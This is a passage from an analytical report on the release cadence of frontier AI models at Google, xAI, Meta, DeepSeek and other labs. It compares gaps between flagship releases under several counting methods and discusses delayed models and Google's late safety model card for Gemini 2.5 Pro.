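- Claude Fable 5.2: 9 November (69)

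## Google: previews, updates under one name, and late general release

Google released four flagship models in 2024 and 2025, all from its Pro tier. The gaps between releases were 302, 48 and 238 days, with a mean of 196 and a median of 238. Google upgraded two of the four without renaming them and never made the other two generally available to developers.

| Model | First public version | Days since previous flagship | Upgrades under the same name | General availability in the API |
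|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9 April 2024 | – | 24 September 2024 | 23 May 2024 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 December 2024 | not a flagship | – | 5 February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 5 February 2025 | 302 | none | never |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 48 | 6 May and 5 June 2025 | 17 June 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 238 | none | never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | not a flagship | – | not by 13 October 2026 |

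The dates come from Google's API release notes, which leave out the first announcement of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google (2024) announced that model on 15 February 2024 as a private preview, which developers had to sign up for, and opened a public preview 54 days later. Dating the model from February would lengthen the first gap from 302 days to 356. In the same announcement, Google said it had released an older and larger model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, to paying subscribers the week before. Starting the series with Ultra would add a gap of about two months and lower the mean to roughly 160 days.

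Neither model from the smaller Flash tier counts as a flagship. Gemini 2.0 Flash is debatable because Google released it first in the 2.0 generation, eight weeks before 2.0 Pro. Counting it would split the 302-day gap into gaps of 246 and 56 days, and the mean and median gaps would both fall to 147 days. Gemini 3 Flash is less debatable because Google said it "rivals larger models at a fraction of the cost", and the larger Gemini 3 Pro had come out only 29 days earlier.

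### Upgrades without a new number

The upgrade count adds the September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and the May and June 2025 versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gaps between releases become 168, 134, 48, 42, 30 and 166 days, with a mean of 98 and a median of 91. The mean is exactly half that of the new-name count, a much bigger difference than for OpenAI or Anthropic.

Google presented both updates to 2.5 Pro as "a new version of our most powerful model". The May version was better at writing code and calling other programs, and the June version added what Google called adaptive thinking.

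The date of the 2024 upgrade is less certain because Google released experimental versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro on 1 and 27 August, before the finished version in September. Dating the upgrade to 1 August instead would leave the mean at 98 days but lower the median to 81.

Two other experimental models fit neither count. Google released gemini-exp-1114 on 14 November 2024 and an "even more powerful" one, gemini-exp-1121, a week later. It listed the base model of both only as "Gemini", so outsiders could not tell whether they were late versions of 1.5 or early versions of 2.0.

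Google also redirected old identifiers to new models, including identifiers that contained a date. From 6 May 2025, programs that requested gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 got the May version, even though the identifier referred to 25 March. From 26 June, they got the stable version. Researchers who recorded only the identifier could therefore have attributed one model's results to another. In March 2026, Google shut down the Gemini 3 Pro preview after 111 days and redirected its identifier to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

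### Three measurements of one gap

The time between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the model that preceded OpenAI's "code red", depends on which 2.5 Pro release is the starting point. Gemini 3 Pro came out 238 days after the first public version of 2.5 Pro, 166 days after the June update, and 154 days after general availability.

The gap is 238 days when only releases under a new name are counted. This is the figure to compare with other developers' gaps or to use in predicting when Google will release its next version number.

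The upgrade count has a gap of 166 days, during which Google's customers got no better Pro model. Someone who had used 2.5 Pro since March received two upgrades in the first ten weeks and then none until November.

The finished version of 2.5 Pro was available for 154 days before a successor appeared. That figure is useful to a company that adopted the model in June and wants to know how soon it was out of date. It is a poor measure of release speed because it runs from the finished version of one model to the preview of the next. A forecaster who took 154 days as Google's normal pace, and counted from the first preview of a new model, would have expected its successor twelve weeks too early.

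The figure also doesn't show how long a company that uses only finished models had to wait for the next one. Google never made Gemini 3 Pro generally available in the API, and its later release notes show no general release of Gemini 3.1 Pro either. Google's next finished flagship was Gemini 4 Argon, released on 13 October 2026, 483 days after the finished version of 2.5 Pro. Counting only general releases would give Google two flagships in 2024 and 2025, 390 days apart.

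### Why Google released experimental versions first

Google said on its developer page *Experimental models* in November 2024 that it released experimental models to gather feedback, get its latest work to developers quickly, and "highlight the pace of innovation happening at Google". The models were not for use in finished products. Google could replace them without notice and did not promise that they would ever become stable. Gemini 2.0 Pro never became stable, and Google scheduled its shutdown for December 2025, ten months after releasing it.

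The history of 2.5 Pro fits the first two reasons, since Google released three versions before it declared the model finished. The release notes do not show how much of the improvement came from users' feedback. The third reason is closer to marketing, which an experimental model could serve as well as a finished one. Koray Kavukcuoglu (2025), chief technology officer of Gemini's developer, Google DeepMind, reported in the launch post, *Gemini 2.5*, that the experimental version had gone straight to first place on LMArena, a public ranking based on people's votes between models' answers.

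Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said at the company's annual I/O conference in May 2025 that Google would once have saved its best models for the event, but was now just as likely to release one "on a Tuesday in March" (Pichai, 2025, *Google I/O 2025*). Gemini 2.5 Pro had come out on a Tuesday in March, 56 days before the speech. Releasing it then instead of at I/O made the gaps on either side of it less even, at 48 and 238 days rather than 104 and 182, but didn't change their average.

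Google soon gave more people access to the experimental version of 2.5 Pro. At launch, people needed a $19.99-a-month subscription to use it in the Gemini app. Four days later, Google began offering it to all free users, a move that 9to5Google called unexpected. On 4 April, Google opened a paid preview to developers.

### The missing model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which describes how a developer built and tested a model and what risks it found. Within days, the newsletter Transformer published *Google breaks its promises*, which called the launch "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and pointed out that Google's announcement did not mention safety.

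The critics relied on Google's public promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports on all significant new public releases more powerful than the current industry frontier. These reports were to cover safety tests, including tests for dangerous capabilities. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) also cites a G7 code of conduct from October 2023 and commitments Google signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

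Google could not easily argue that the White House promise did not apply to 2.5 Pro. It advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", which amounts to a claim that it was ahead of the frontier. Anyone could use the model, so it was also a public release in the ordinary sense. But the passages that the critics quoted set no deadline for a report, so Google could still say that it was late but had not broken the promise.

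A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that its documentation was "forthcoming". Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, 22 days after the launch and 18 days after it began opening the model to free users. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". Google promised a fuller technical report once the model family was generally available.

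Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He noted that it lacked key results, such as those from attempts to trick the model into giving instructions for biological weapons. He suggested that the results might be missing because Google hadn't finished its safety tests before the release, or because it had adopted a policy of withholding them until the model left preview and reached all users.

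Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) supports the second explanation, though it does not rule out the first. According to the card, Google publishes a detailed technical report once per model family, and the next was due after the 2.5 series became generally available. Under that policy, labeling a model a "preview" warned developers that it might change and also postponed the full safety report while the public was already using the model. A model that never left preview might not trigger the report at all.

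Google published a longer report in late June, less than two weeks after general availability but about three months after the first public version. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, wrote that it came "months after the full version was released", which is true only if the full version means the one from March.

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter asking Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, and to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5.

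### Fast Flash releases and a late flagship in 2026

Google released a new flagship in February 2026, then did not release another for almost eight months. The numbers in brackets are days since the previous flagship.

- Gemini 3.1 Pro: 19 February (93)
- Gemini 3.5 Flash: 19 May (not a flagship)
- Gemini 3.6 Flash: 21 July (not a flagship)
- Gemini 3.7 Flash: 13 August (not a flagship)
- Gemini 3.8 Flash: 2 September (not a flagship)
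- Gemini 4 Argon: 13 October (236)

Google had expected to release 3.5 Pro sooner. When it launched 3.5 Flash in May, it told customers in *Gemini 3.5* that it was already using 3.5 Pro internally and looked forward to releasing it "next month". In July, Google said the model was still in testing, according to Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026). The model was still unreleased on 3 September, when Shao (2026) compared the Pro and Flash tiers in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*. The four Flash models had come out 35 days apart on average.

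Flash models are easier to improve quickly. Shao cites a Wall Street Journal report that they need less computing power to modify, so several research teams can try different approaches at once. Google also had a commercial reason to favour a cheaper model, because it was short of computing capacity while demand for its API was growing.

The Journal also reported that Google had discarded candidates for 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on Flash. If so, Google's fast progress with Flash helped delay its flagship by raising the standard for a new Pro model.

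Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, but only as "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported that access was starting with a very limited group of testers focused on cybersecurity. Google opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers 13 days later, according to a second post also titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Argon was generally available in the API from its first public day, unlike the five Pro models before it. Google's release notes up to that day list no Gemini 3.5 Pro.

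The 236-day gap makes Google's progress look slower than it was. By early September, Gemini 3.8 Flash was the company's highest-scoring model on Artificial Analysis's index, so customers could get a better model than the February flagship. But it ranked only tenth among all developers' models. A count of every Gemini release would have shown Google speeding up that summer, while its best model was falling behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

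## xAI, Meta and DeepSeek: announced successors that came late or never

xAI, Meta and DeepSeek each failed to release a model that people were waiting for (Grok 3.5, Llama 4 Behemoth and DeepSeek-R2), as did Google with Gemini 3.5 Pro. The three labs' flagship releases were 25 to 368 days apart, a wider range than at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### xAI's four flagships

xAI released four flagships between August 2024 and November 2025. The mean gap was 154 days and the median was 142.

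| Model | Release date | Days since previous flagship | xAI's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 13 August 2024 | – | "a significant step forward from our previous model Grok-1.5" |
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 188 | "our most advanced model yet" |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 142 | "the most intelligent model in the world" |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 131 | "significant improvements to the real-world usability of Grok" |

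Three of the dates come from xAI's launch posts: *Grok-2 Beta Release* (2024), *Grok 4* (2025) and *Grok 4.1* (2025). Its post for the other model, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), is dated 19 February, but the company announced the launch late on Monday 17 February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025).

Epoch AI's *Grok 3* dates the model by its API release on 9 April 2025, and Epoch AI lists Grok 2 only in a version from 12 December 2024. Using those two dates would give gaps between releases of 118 and 91 days instead of 188 and 142, and would make xAI look about as fast as Anthropic.

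Grok 4.1 is the most debatable of the four. xAI said that the model kept the intelligence of its predecessors and that the new training had gone into style, personality, helpfulness and alignment. In blind comparisons on live traffic, users chose it over the previous model 65% of the time. It also took first place on LMArena's public ranking, where Grok 4 had been 33rd. But developers did not get the same model through the API. Two days after the launch, xAI gave them only two "fast" versions (VentureBeat, 2025). If Grok 4.1 is not counted, xAI's next flagship was Grok 4.20, which came out in February 2026, 223 days after Grok 4.

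The release date of Grok 4.1 is also debatable. From 1 to 14 November, xAI sent a growing share of its users' requests to early versions of the model without telling them. The table uses the launch date, 17 November, because nobody could choose the model before then.

### What Elon Musk had promised

Musk often announces release dates for xAI's models in public, so the table below can show how late they were, counted in days from the end of the period he named.

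| Model | Date Musk first gave | Actual release | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | May 2024 | 13 August 2024 | 74 |
| Grok 3 | end of 2024 | 17 February 2025 | 48 |
| Grok 3.5 | week of 5 May 2025 | never | – |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 9 July 2025 | on time |
| Grok 5 | end of 2025 | not by 12 August 2026 | at least 224 |

The Decoder (2024) reported in July 2024 that Musk had postponed Grok 2's release from May to August. He attributed the delay partly to the time needed to remove other language models' output from the training data. xAI released the model in August.

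In the same month, Musk said that xAI would train Grok 3 on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors and release it by the end of the year. In August he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Grok 3 would "hopefully" be ready in 2024, "if we're lucky". xAI did not start up the supercomputer with the H100s until September, which left at most four months to train, test and launch the model by the end of the year.

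After 2024 ended without Grok 3, TMTPOST's *AI Giants Delay Release of Next-Generation Models* (2025) noted similar delays at Anthropic and Google, and suggested that developers were running into the limits of making models better by making them bigger. It also mentioned xAI's small team as a simpler explanation. The 48-day delay is weak evidence for a technical limit, since xAI did release the model and said it had used 10 to 15 times as much computing power as for Grok 2. But the delay would have been longer if xAI had waited for a finished product, since it described Grok 3 at launch as an early preview that was still in training.

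Even a release date a few days away proved unreliable for Grok 3.5. On 10 April 2025, Musk said the model was coming "soonish", according to LatestLY (2025). On 29 April, Buntz (2025) reported in *Musk teases Grok 3.5, AI model that reasons from ‘first principles’* that top-tier subscribers would get it "next week". About two weeks later, Musk wrote that it was "still too rough around the edges" and needed "another week or so" (LatestLY, *Grok 3.5 Launch Delayed by xAI*, 2025). By 27 June, xAI had dropped the model and gone straight to Grok 4, according to TestingCatalog (2025).

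TestingCatalog linked that decision to another round of training for a coding model. It also guessed that xAI had reconsidered its position after OpenAI and Google released strong new models. Musk's comments support only the first explanation. According to Teslarati, he promised in late June that Grok 4 would come out "just after July 4th", following one more big training run. It came out on 9 July, less than two weeks after he made that promise. Grok 3.5 had missed the release date he gave a week ahead.

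Musk wrote in August 2025 that Grok 5 would be out before the end of the year, and in November he postponed it to the first quarter of 2026. On 12 August 2026 xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.6 instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

By then Musk had also set a much faster schedule. In June 2026 he said the company would release a model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). Grok 4.5 followed on 8 July and Grok 4.6 on 12 August, which fits a monthly schedule but does not show whether the company trained Grok 4.6 from scratch.

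xAI's record of missed dates is partly a result of Musk's habit of giving them. A company that says nothing about its plans cannot be late, however long its customers wait.

### Meta: four Llama versions in 2024, then a year without a flagship

Meta released Llama 3, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 within eight months in 2024, but only the first two were flagships. The largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters, or weights. Llama 3.2 added smaller models, some of which could interpret images, and Llama 3.3 was a single 70-billion-parameter model that cost much less to run. Epoch AI scores the best Llama 3.2 and 3.3 models slightly below the largest Llama 3.1 model.

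| Model | Release date | Days since previous flagship |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | – |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | 96 |
| Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | not a flagship |
| Llama 3.3 | 6 December 2024 | not a flagship |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 April 2025 | 256 |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 368 |

The two gaps between Meta's flagship releases that ended by December 2025 averaged 176 days. Counting Llama 3.2 and 3.3 as flagships would cut the average to 88 days and make Meta look almost as fast as OpenAI, even though the best model Meta offered hardly changed between July 2024 and April 2025.

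Llama 4 is harder to classify. Meta released two models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025, and announced a much larger third model, Behemoth, which was still in training. The table includes Maverick because it was the best publicly available Llama 4 model. But Fortune (2025) called Behemoth the flagship and the other two "lesser models". On that view, Meta never released a Llama 4 flagship, and the gap between its flagships, from Llama 3.1 to Muse Spark, was 624 days.

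Six weeks after the announcement, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed Behemoth because engineers were struggling to improve it substantially. According to Fortune's summary, Meta had first postponed the model to June and now expected it in the "fall or later". Meta declined to comment and had never publicly committed to a date. The Journal also reported that the delays had raised concerns inside Meta about its AI spending. The company planned about $72 billion of capital expenditure that year, most of it for AI.

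Meta then reorganised its AI work. In June 2025 it agreed to pay about $14 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. At the end of that month Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put Wang in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In July the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but had held it back because of poor results in internal tests. It also reported that testing had stopped once the new division was formed, and that the division's leaders had discussed developing a closed model instead.

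Meta's next flagship was Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as available through an API, whereas Meta had let people download the weights of its Llama models. The order of events suggests that the reorganisation contributed to the 368-day gap, since a new team had to choose a new direction after Behemoth had failed to meet expectations. It does not show how much of the delay came from the change of plan rather than the technical problems.

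Meta said at the Llama 4 launch that it had used the unfinished Behemoth model to help train Scout and Maverick, so some of the work on Behemoth reached the public through those smaller models.

### DeepSeek: updates instead of R2

DeepSeek released V3, its general model, at the end of 2024 and the reasoning model R1 25 days later. R1 used the same underlying model as V3, so DeepSeek did not build R1 from scratch in those 25 days. DeepSeek then ran the two lines in parallel, as OpenAI did.

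| Model | Release date | Gap in days, upgrade count | Gap in days, new-name count |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 25 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | 24 March 2025 | not a flagship | not a flagship |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | 28 May 2025 | 128 | not counted |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 85 | 213 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 102 | 102 |
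| DeepSeek-V4 | 24 April 2026 | 144 | 144 |

Up to the end of 2025, the mean gap was 85 days in the upgrade count and 113 in the new-name count. The dates come from Epoch AI's table, except the one for V3.1, which the table omits. DeepSeek announced V3.1 on 21 August. The March update to V3 does not count as a flagship because R1 was still the stronger model.

DeepSeek released an experimental version of V3.2 on 29 September, nine weeks before the finished one. It described this version mainly as a test of a more efficient way to process long texts, with performance similar to V3.1's, so the table uses the December date. Using the September date would shorten the gap before V3.2 from 102 days to 39 and lengthen the gap after it from 144 to 207.

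For much of 2025, people expected DeepSeek to release R2. Reuters reported in February that the company had planned to release it in early May but now wanted to do so sooner. R2 did not appear. Instead, DeepSeek updated R1 in late May and then released V3.1, which combined the functions of the two earlier lines because it could answer either directly or after step-by-step reasoning.

News organisations reported several reasons for the delay. In June, The Information reported that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was not satisfied with R2's performance. It added that a shortage of Nvidia processors in China, caused by American export controls, could make the model hard to offer widely. In August, the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use processors from the Chinese company Huawei, but that DeepSeek had failed to complete a successful training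 run on them. The company had gone back to Nvidia's processors for training and was trying to use Huawei's only to run the model. The newspaper also reported that preparing the training data had taken longer than expected.

These explanations are compatible, since a failed training run could leave a chief executive unhappy with a model's progress. But they all come from unnamed people, and DeepSeek never announced R2 or gave a date for it. The evidence that R2 was late is therefore weaker than the evidence for Behemoth, which Meta had announced, or for Grok 3.5, which Musk had promised for a particular week. DeepSeek may also have released what would have been R2 under another name, perhaps as the May update to R1 or as part of V3.1.

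If only newly named models are counted, DeepSeek appears inactive for the 213 days between R1 and V3.1, although its customers got a better reasoning model in the middle of that period. The gap between whole-number versions is even less informative, because DeepSeek released four other flagship models in the 484 days between V3 and V4.

### Steadier releases at Alibaba and Moonshot

Alibaba and Moonshot, two other Chinese developers, released flagships at a more regular pace. Alibaba released Qwen2 in June 2024, Qwen2.5 in September, Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025, Qwen3 in April and a preview of Qwen3-Max in September. By Epoch AI's dates, and counting Qwen3-Max from its preview, the gaps were 104, 128, 93 and 130 days. Moonshot released Kimi K2 on 12 July 2025 and K2 Thinking 117 days later. Its next three flagships, K2.5, K2.6 and K3, followed in 2026 at intervals of 82, 83 and 87 days. Both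 companies' longest gaps were shorter than Meta's and xAI's.

### The three labs' flagships in 2026

The dates up to mid-August come from Epoch. The numbers in brackets are days since the same developer's previous flagship, including upgrades.

- xAI: Grok 4.20 on 17 February (92), Grok 4.3 on 17 April (59), Grok 4.5 on 8 July (82) and Grok 4.6 on 12 August (35)
- Meta: Muse Spark on 8 April (368), Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July (92) and Muse Spark 1.2 on 5 August (27)
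- DeepSeek: V4 on 24 April (144) and an updated V4 Pro on 13 August (111)

Grok 4.3 may not count as a new flagship, because Epoch scores it about three points below Grok 4.20, the model it followed. Grok 4.5 is a stronger candidate because Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described it as the company's smartest model yet, and its first since going public and buying the coding company Cursor.

### Why release tables understate long waits

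A table of releases leaves out cancelled models, but they lengthened some of the longest gaps between the models it lists. If xAI had released Grok 3.5 on 11 May 2025, the last day of the promised week, the 142 days between Grok 3 and Grok 4 would have been split into gaps of 83 and 59 days. If Meta had released Behemoth at the end of June, its 368-day gap would have been split into gaps of 86 and 282 days.

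The average gap is also too low if it leaves out the time since the latest release. The length of that gap is unknown until the next model comes out, so a table that ends in December 2025 cannot include it.

| Developer | Mean completed gap by the end of 2025 | Days since latest flagship on 31 December 2025 | Final length of that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 154 | 44 | 92 |
| Meta | 176 | 270 | 368 |
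| DeepSeek, new-name count | 113 | 30 | 144 |

The omission matters most for Meta. By the end of 2025, its customers had waited 270 days for a new flagship, longer than either completed gap, but the 176-day average excludes that wait. Statisticians call such an unfinished interval "censored" because only its minimum length, here 270 days, is known.

One simple correction is to add the unfinished wait to the total time and divide by the number of completed gaps. This gives (96 + 256 + 270) / 2, or 311 days, for Meta, 168 days for xAI and 123 for DeepSeek. The corrected figure was closer to the next gap than the uncorrected average for Meta and DeepSeek, but further from it for xAI, which sped up. With only two or three completed gaps per company, the correction mainly keeps a long unfinished wait from being left out of the average, which matters when forecasting from past gaps.

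Even an average that includes every gap understates the gap a typical customer experiences, because long gaps cover more days than short ones. Meta's three gaps from Llama 3 to Muse Spark lasted 96, 256 and 368 days, a mean of 240. But a customer who started using Meta's models on a random day in that period had a 51% chance of starting during the longest gap. Weighting each gap by its length gives such customers an average gap of (96² + 256² + 368²) / 720, or 292 days, which is 52 days more than the ordinary mean.

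The choice of companies can add to the bias. A comparison of today's best-known developers leaves out any that stopped releasing models, and Meta might have been left out in early 2026. By August it had released three versions of Muse Spark in four months, and a table that started with the first of them would place Meta among the fastest developers in the industry.

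## How the labs' release rates compare, and why the pace rose

The six labs together released 10 flagships under new names in 2024 and 20 in 2025. Upgrades that kept an old name bring the totals to 12 and 23. Every lab except Meta released more in 2025 than in 2024.

| Developer | New names, 2024 | New names, 2025 | Median gap | Longest gap | With upgrades, 2024 | With upgrades, 2025 | Median gap | Longest gap |
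|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | 5 | 84 | 122 | 3 | 5 | 84 | 122 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 5 | 81 | 249 | 3 | 5 | 87 | 125 |
| Google | 1 | 3 | 238 | 302 | 2 | 5 | 91 | 168 |
| xAI | 1 | 3 | 142 | 188 | 1 | 3 | 142 | 188 |
| Meta | 2 | 1 | 176 | 256 | 2 | 1 | 176 | 256 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 3 | 102 | 213 | 1 | 4 | 93.5 | 128 |
| All six | 10 | 20 | – | – | 12 | 23 | – | – |

DeepSeek's row shows how to calculate the median gap. It released flagships on 26 December 2024 and on 20 January, 28 May, 21 August and 1 December 2025, which gives gaps of 25, 128, 85 and 102 days. The median is 93.5 days, halfway between the middle two values, 85 and 102. The May release was an upgrade to R1 under the same name. Leaving it out merges the gaps of 128 and 85 days into one of 213 and raises the median to 102 days.

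In the upgrade count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek all have median gaps between 84 and 93.5 days. Google looks almost three times slower than OpenAI in the new-name count mainly because it improved its models without renaming them. xAI and Meta were the two slowest labs in the upgrade count, and Meta's figures leave out a long gap that had not ended by the close of 2025.

### Did every lab speed up?

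The six labs released 10 new flagship names in 2024 and 20 in 2025. If they had released them on random days at a constant rate, at least 20 of the 30 would have fallen in 2025 about 5% of the time. The true increase was probably smaller than a doubling, because the 2024 count starts late for some labs and omits Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Grok-1.5 and DeepSeek-V2, all from the first half of that year. Adding those three makes the increase 54%, from 13 to 20, and a constant rate would put at least 20 of the 33 in 2025 about 15% of the time.

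The second halves of the two years are easier to compare. The labs released five new-name flagships from July to December 2024 and eleven in the same months of 2025. Including upgrades, the totals were seven and eleven. The faster pace continued in 2026, when the same labs released 16 new-name flagships in the first eight months, a rate of 24 a year.

Anthropic is the clearest case of a lab speeding up. The gaps between xAI's releases also shortened, from 188 days to 142 and then 131, though the last figure depends on counting Grok 4.1. OpenAI's average gap fell from 103 days for gaps ending in 2024 to 74 days for those ending in 2025. Without the 29-day gap before GPT-5.2, the 2025 average would be 86 days.

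Google and DeepSeek show no steady trend, and Meta slowed down. Google's total rose from one new flagship name in 2024 to three in 2025, partly because of when Gemini 2.0 Pro came out. If Google had released it in December 2024 instead of February 2025, the total would have been two in each year.

### Did releases bunch together?

Between 17 November and 11 December 2025, all of the six labs except Meta released a new flagship: Grok 4.1 from xAI, Gemini 3 Pro from Google, Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic, V3.2 from DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI.

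Labs that release often will sometimes release close together by chance. Suppose each lab had kept its 2025 rate but picked its days at random. OpenAI released five flagships that year, so its chance of releasing at least one in any given 25 days would be 1 − e^(−5 × 25/365), or 29%. Anthropic's chance would be the same. Google and xAI released three flagships each, so their chances would each be 19%. The chance that all four would release in those 25 days is 0.29 × 0.29 × 0.19 × 0.19, or about 0.3%.

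That is the chance for one particular period, and a year contains many overlapping ones. A run is complete whenever one lab releases a flagship after the other three have each released one in the previous 24 days. OpenAI would complete a run about 0.04 times a year, which is its five releases multiplied by the 71% chance that it had not released a flagship in those 24 days and by the chances that each of the other three labs had. The total for all four labs is about 0.15 runs a year, or one every seven years.

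Treating release days as random is not quite realistic, because labs rarely replace a flagship within a month. The last column of the table assumes that no lab releases twice in the same period, which makes runs more frequent.

| Labs releasing a flagship | Period | Expected frequency, random days | Expected frequency, no lab twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | 25 days | every 7 years | every 3.5 years |
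| Any four of the six | 25 days | every 17 months | every 10 months |
| Any five of the six | 25 days | every 13 years | every 7 years |
| Any four of the six | 13 days | every 6 years | every 5 years |

The first row makes the run look more surprising than it was, because nobody would have named those four labs in advance. A run by any four labs would have been equally striking, and one should happen by chance about once a year. It happened twice in 2025, including in February, when Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI released Gemini 2.0 Pro, Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 within 23 days.

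The November cluster is harder to explain by chance if it includes DeepSeek, or if it starts with GPT-5.1, since four labs released flagships in the 13 days from 12 to 24 November. But a search through two years of dates is likely to find some unusual pattern, so the dates alone are weak evidence that the labs were reacting to each other.

Labs could also release models close together because their staff take holidays at the same time. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released new models within three days. Altman told CNBC that week that all the labs were speeding up, and that the recent burst was partly because everyone was back from summer holidays. His remarks appear in IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's *‘Model fatigue’ sets in as AI labs race*.

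Ahmed Abbasi, a business professor at the University of Notre Dame, told CNBC that the timing of the releases was no coincidence. Noah Faro, head of technology at the AI finance company Farsight, said that labs can guess at rivals' plans from the supply of cloud computing and from industry gossip. Neither man gave an example of a lab moving a launch because of a rival's plans. The report that OpenAI brought GPT-5.2 forward during its "code red" is more direct evidence.

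Weeks with many model releases often include few flagships. Fortune (2024) described such weeks as almost humdrum by September 2024, after Google, Meta, OpenAI and the research institute AI2 had all released models within days. None of those models counts as a new flagship, and only Google's upgrade of Gemini 1.5 Pro counts as an upgrade. In August 2025, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI launched models within 24 hours, and Every's *Vibe Check* (2025) suggested that the labs may have deliberately timed their launches to interfere with one another's. Anthropic's Opus 4.1 was the only flagship among them, though GPT-5 followed two days later.

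### Why published counts disagree

Published counts of releases in 2024 and 2025 differ by a factor of about four. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted 12 releases in 2024 and 24 in 2025. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated report based on an online release tracker, gives 55 and 84.

| Count | Labs | Releases included | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
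|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New-name count | 6 | flagships with a new name or number | 10 | 20 | 100% |
| Upgrade count | 6 | the same, plus upgrades under old names | 12 | 23 | 92% |
| Segreto | 7 | flagships, with same-day launches as one | 12 | 24 | 100% |
| Keenable | 10 | all public frontier language models | 55 | 84 | 53% |

Keenable's totals are higher because they cover more labs and include models besides each lab's best. They rose by a smaller percentage because the 2024 total already included many secondary models.

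Counting more labs shortens the average gap between releases even if no lab speeds up. Ten labs that each release a model every 100 days together release one every ten days on average. The Chinese article *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (新智元, 2026) reports a new flagship every six days by combining OpenAI and Anthropic with ten Chinese companies. For OpenAI and Anthropic alone, the average was 19 days. An investor's blog post (Tunguz, 2026) puts the rate at two new models every three days.

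Segreto's average gaps between releases at individual labs also shrink faster than the flagship dates suggest. They fall from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 for Anthropic, and from 103 to 52 for OpenAI. The flagship dates, including upgrades, give the same averages for 2024, but 80 days for Anthropic and 74 for OpenAI in 2025. The difference appears to come from which models and gaps Segreto counted. The 2025 figures match a longer list of models, which adds Claude Haiku 4.5 for Anthropic and o3-mini and GPT-4.1 for OpenAI, but only if each year's average leaves out the gap that spans New Year. For Anthropic, that gap was the longest, at 125 days.

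Leaving out releases, by contrast, makes a lab look slow. The software company SoftwareSeni lists a 26-week gap between Anthropic's Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, but this skips Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic released three new flagships in those 26 weeks, including Opus 4.5.

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI were accelerating while Google, Meta and DeepSeek were not. It counted only major versions and measured the number of releases over the previous four quarters. It described Google as flat through 2025, whereas Google's new-name count rose from one to three. The difference probably comes from the date assigned to Gemini 2.0. If Gemini 2.0 dates from the Flash model of December 2024 rather than the Pro model of February 2025, Google had two new generations in each year.

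SwiftAlerts' rule was also hard to apply consistently, since its list of major versions includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. SwiftAlerts counted no Meta releases in the year to June 2026, although Meta released Muse Spark that April. Muse Spark scores about three points higher on Epoch AI's index than DeepSeek-V4, which SwiftAlerts did count. Segreto missed Muse Spark too. Including it would not make Meta one of the accelerating labs, but it would refute the claim that Meta had stopped releasing frontier models.

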